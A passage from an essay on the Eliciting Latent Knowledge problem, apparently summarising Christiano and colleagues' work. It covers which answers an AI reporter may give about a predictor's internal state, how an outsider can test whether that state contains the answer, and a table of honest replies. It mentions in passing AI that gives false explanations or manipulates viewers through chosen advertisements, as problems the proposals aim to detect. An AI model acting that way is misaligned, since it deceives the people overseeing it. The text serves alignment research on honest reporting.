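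Under this restriction, it is better for the owner to ask why the stone looks like yesterday's. The ordinary explanation is that it has been lying there undisturbed. The reporter must not give that explanation when it is false, but it doesn't have to supply the true one. Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as an answer, meaning everything the person doesn't model and treats as noise. They would also accept "Something beyond my ken has happened to bring about this outcome." So if the diamond's atoms have been replaced, the reporter can deny that the stone has lain there undisturbed without deciding whether it is the same stone.

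They use two questions to a man called Bob, whose brain contains tiny machines, to show when an explanation is acceptable and when it is wrong. When Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, the machines cause him to say 7. "Randomness" is an acceptable explanation, because she never expected a better one. When she asks for the capital of France, he says "Paris", but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have recalled it. It would be plainly wrong to say that he answered "because he learned the answer in school", even if nobody understands the machine.

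Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the allowance has a drawback, because "chance" covers both real noise and clever plans that work in ways people cannot follow. Their reporter would still have to reveal that the people who look happy on camera are dead, but not that someone chose an advertisement because, five years later, its viewers will want to devote their lives to making paperclips. They hope to handle such manipulation separately, by comparing the viewer with versions of herself who saw other advertisements that she would have been equally willing to watch. If only one version cares about paperclips, her conclusion carries little weight. They present this as a tentative idea with many complications.

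The owner also has to distinguish "something beyond my ken has happened" from "the state does not record what happened". Only the first is a claim about events, namely that something unusual occurred. If the reporter used the first sentence whenever it had no answer, the owner would mistake every gap in the predictor's record for a mysterious intervention.

Christiano and colleagues think that narrow answers may be enough because people who are safe can work out the harder questions later. This fits the argument about values. The reporter tells the owner that someone has replaced the atoms, and she decides whether that counts as losing her diamond. But the approach doesn't help her if the state lacks the stone's history or holds it in a form nobody can read, because the reporter then can't answer a plain question any better than a difficult one.

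### Telling the situations apart

Suppose an outsider can run the predictor, inspect its state and stage events in the vault, but has no translator. She should first test whether the question is clear, which she can do without the network. She gives several people a complete account of what happened to the diamond and asks each whether it is the same one. If they disagree, she asks what they mean by "the same". If people who share a meaning give the same answer, they disagree only about the word, and more evidence about the vault would not help. The test works only for events that people can follow.

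If the question has an answer, she can look for two inputs that have different right answers but lead to the same state. She has the guard swap the stones on one night but not on another, then compares the predictor's states for the two recordings once the frames showing the guard's hands have left the predictor's window. If the states are identical, no reporter can get the answer from them. If she finds no such pair, she learns little about thefts she did not think to stage.

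When the states differ, the difference may still not contain the answer in a usable form. To find out, the owner asks the predictor to forecast what an honest jeweller will report, again after the cleaning has left the window. Suppose the guard swaps the stones on a random half of 20 nights and every forecast is right. Luck is a poor explanation, because guessing by coin flip would get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts. The state must then contain the answer on those nights, even if every attempt to read it directly fails. The forecasts could replace a translator as long as jewellers stayed honest, but on a night when a thief might bribe one, the owner would need to read the state itself.

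She may also find that the states differ but neither the forecasts nor any reporter can use the difference. Then she doesn't know whether the answer is missing or only hidden, and an honest reporter should not pretend to know either.

| Situation | Sign | Honest answer to "Is this the same diamond?" |
|---|---|---|
| The state lacks the answer | A swap and a return lead to the same state | "The predictor did not record this. The guard puts the stones back in their own places on 70 per cent of nights. My guess from the recording is yes." |
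| The state contains the answer, but nobody can read it | The predictor correctly forecasts an honest jeweller's findings, but every reporter so far fails | "The predictor seems to have registered this, but I can't read it. It forecasts that a jeweller would report a match." |
| The question has no answer | People who know all the facts disagree until they say what they mean by "same" | "That depends on what you mean. A diamond has always been on the pedestal, but someone has replaced all its atoms." |
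| The outsider cannot tell whether the answer is missing or hidden | The states differ, but no forecast or reporter can make use of the difference | "I can't answer, and I don't know whether the predictor has registered it." |
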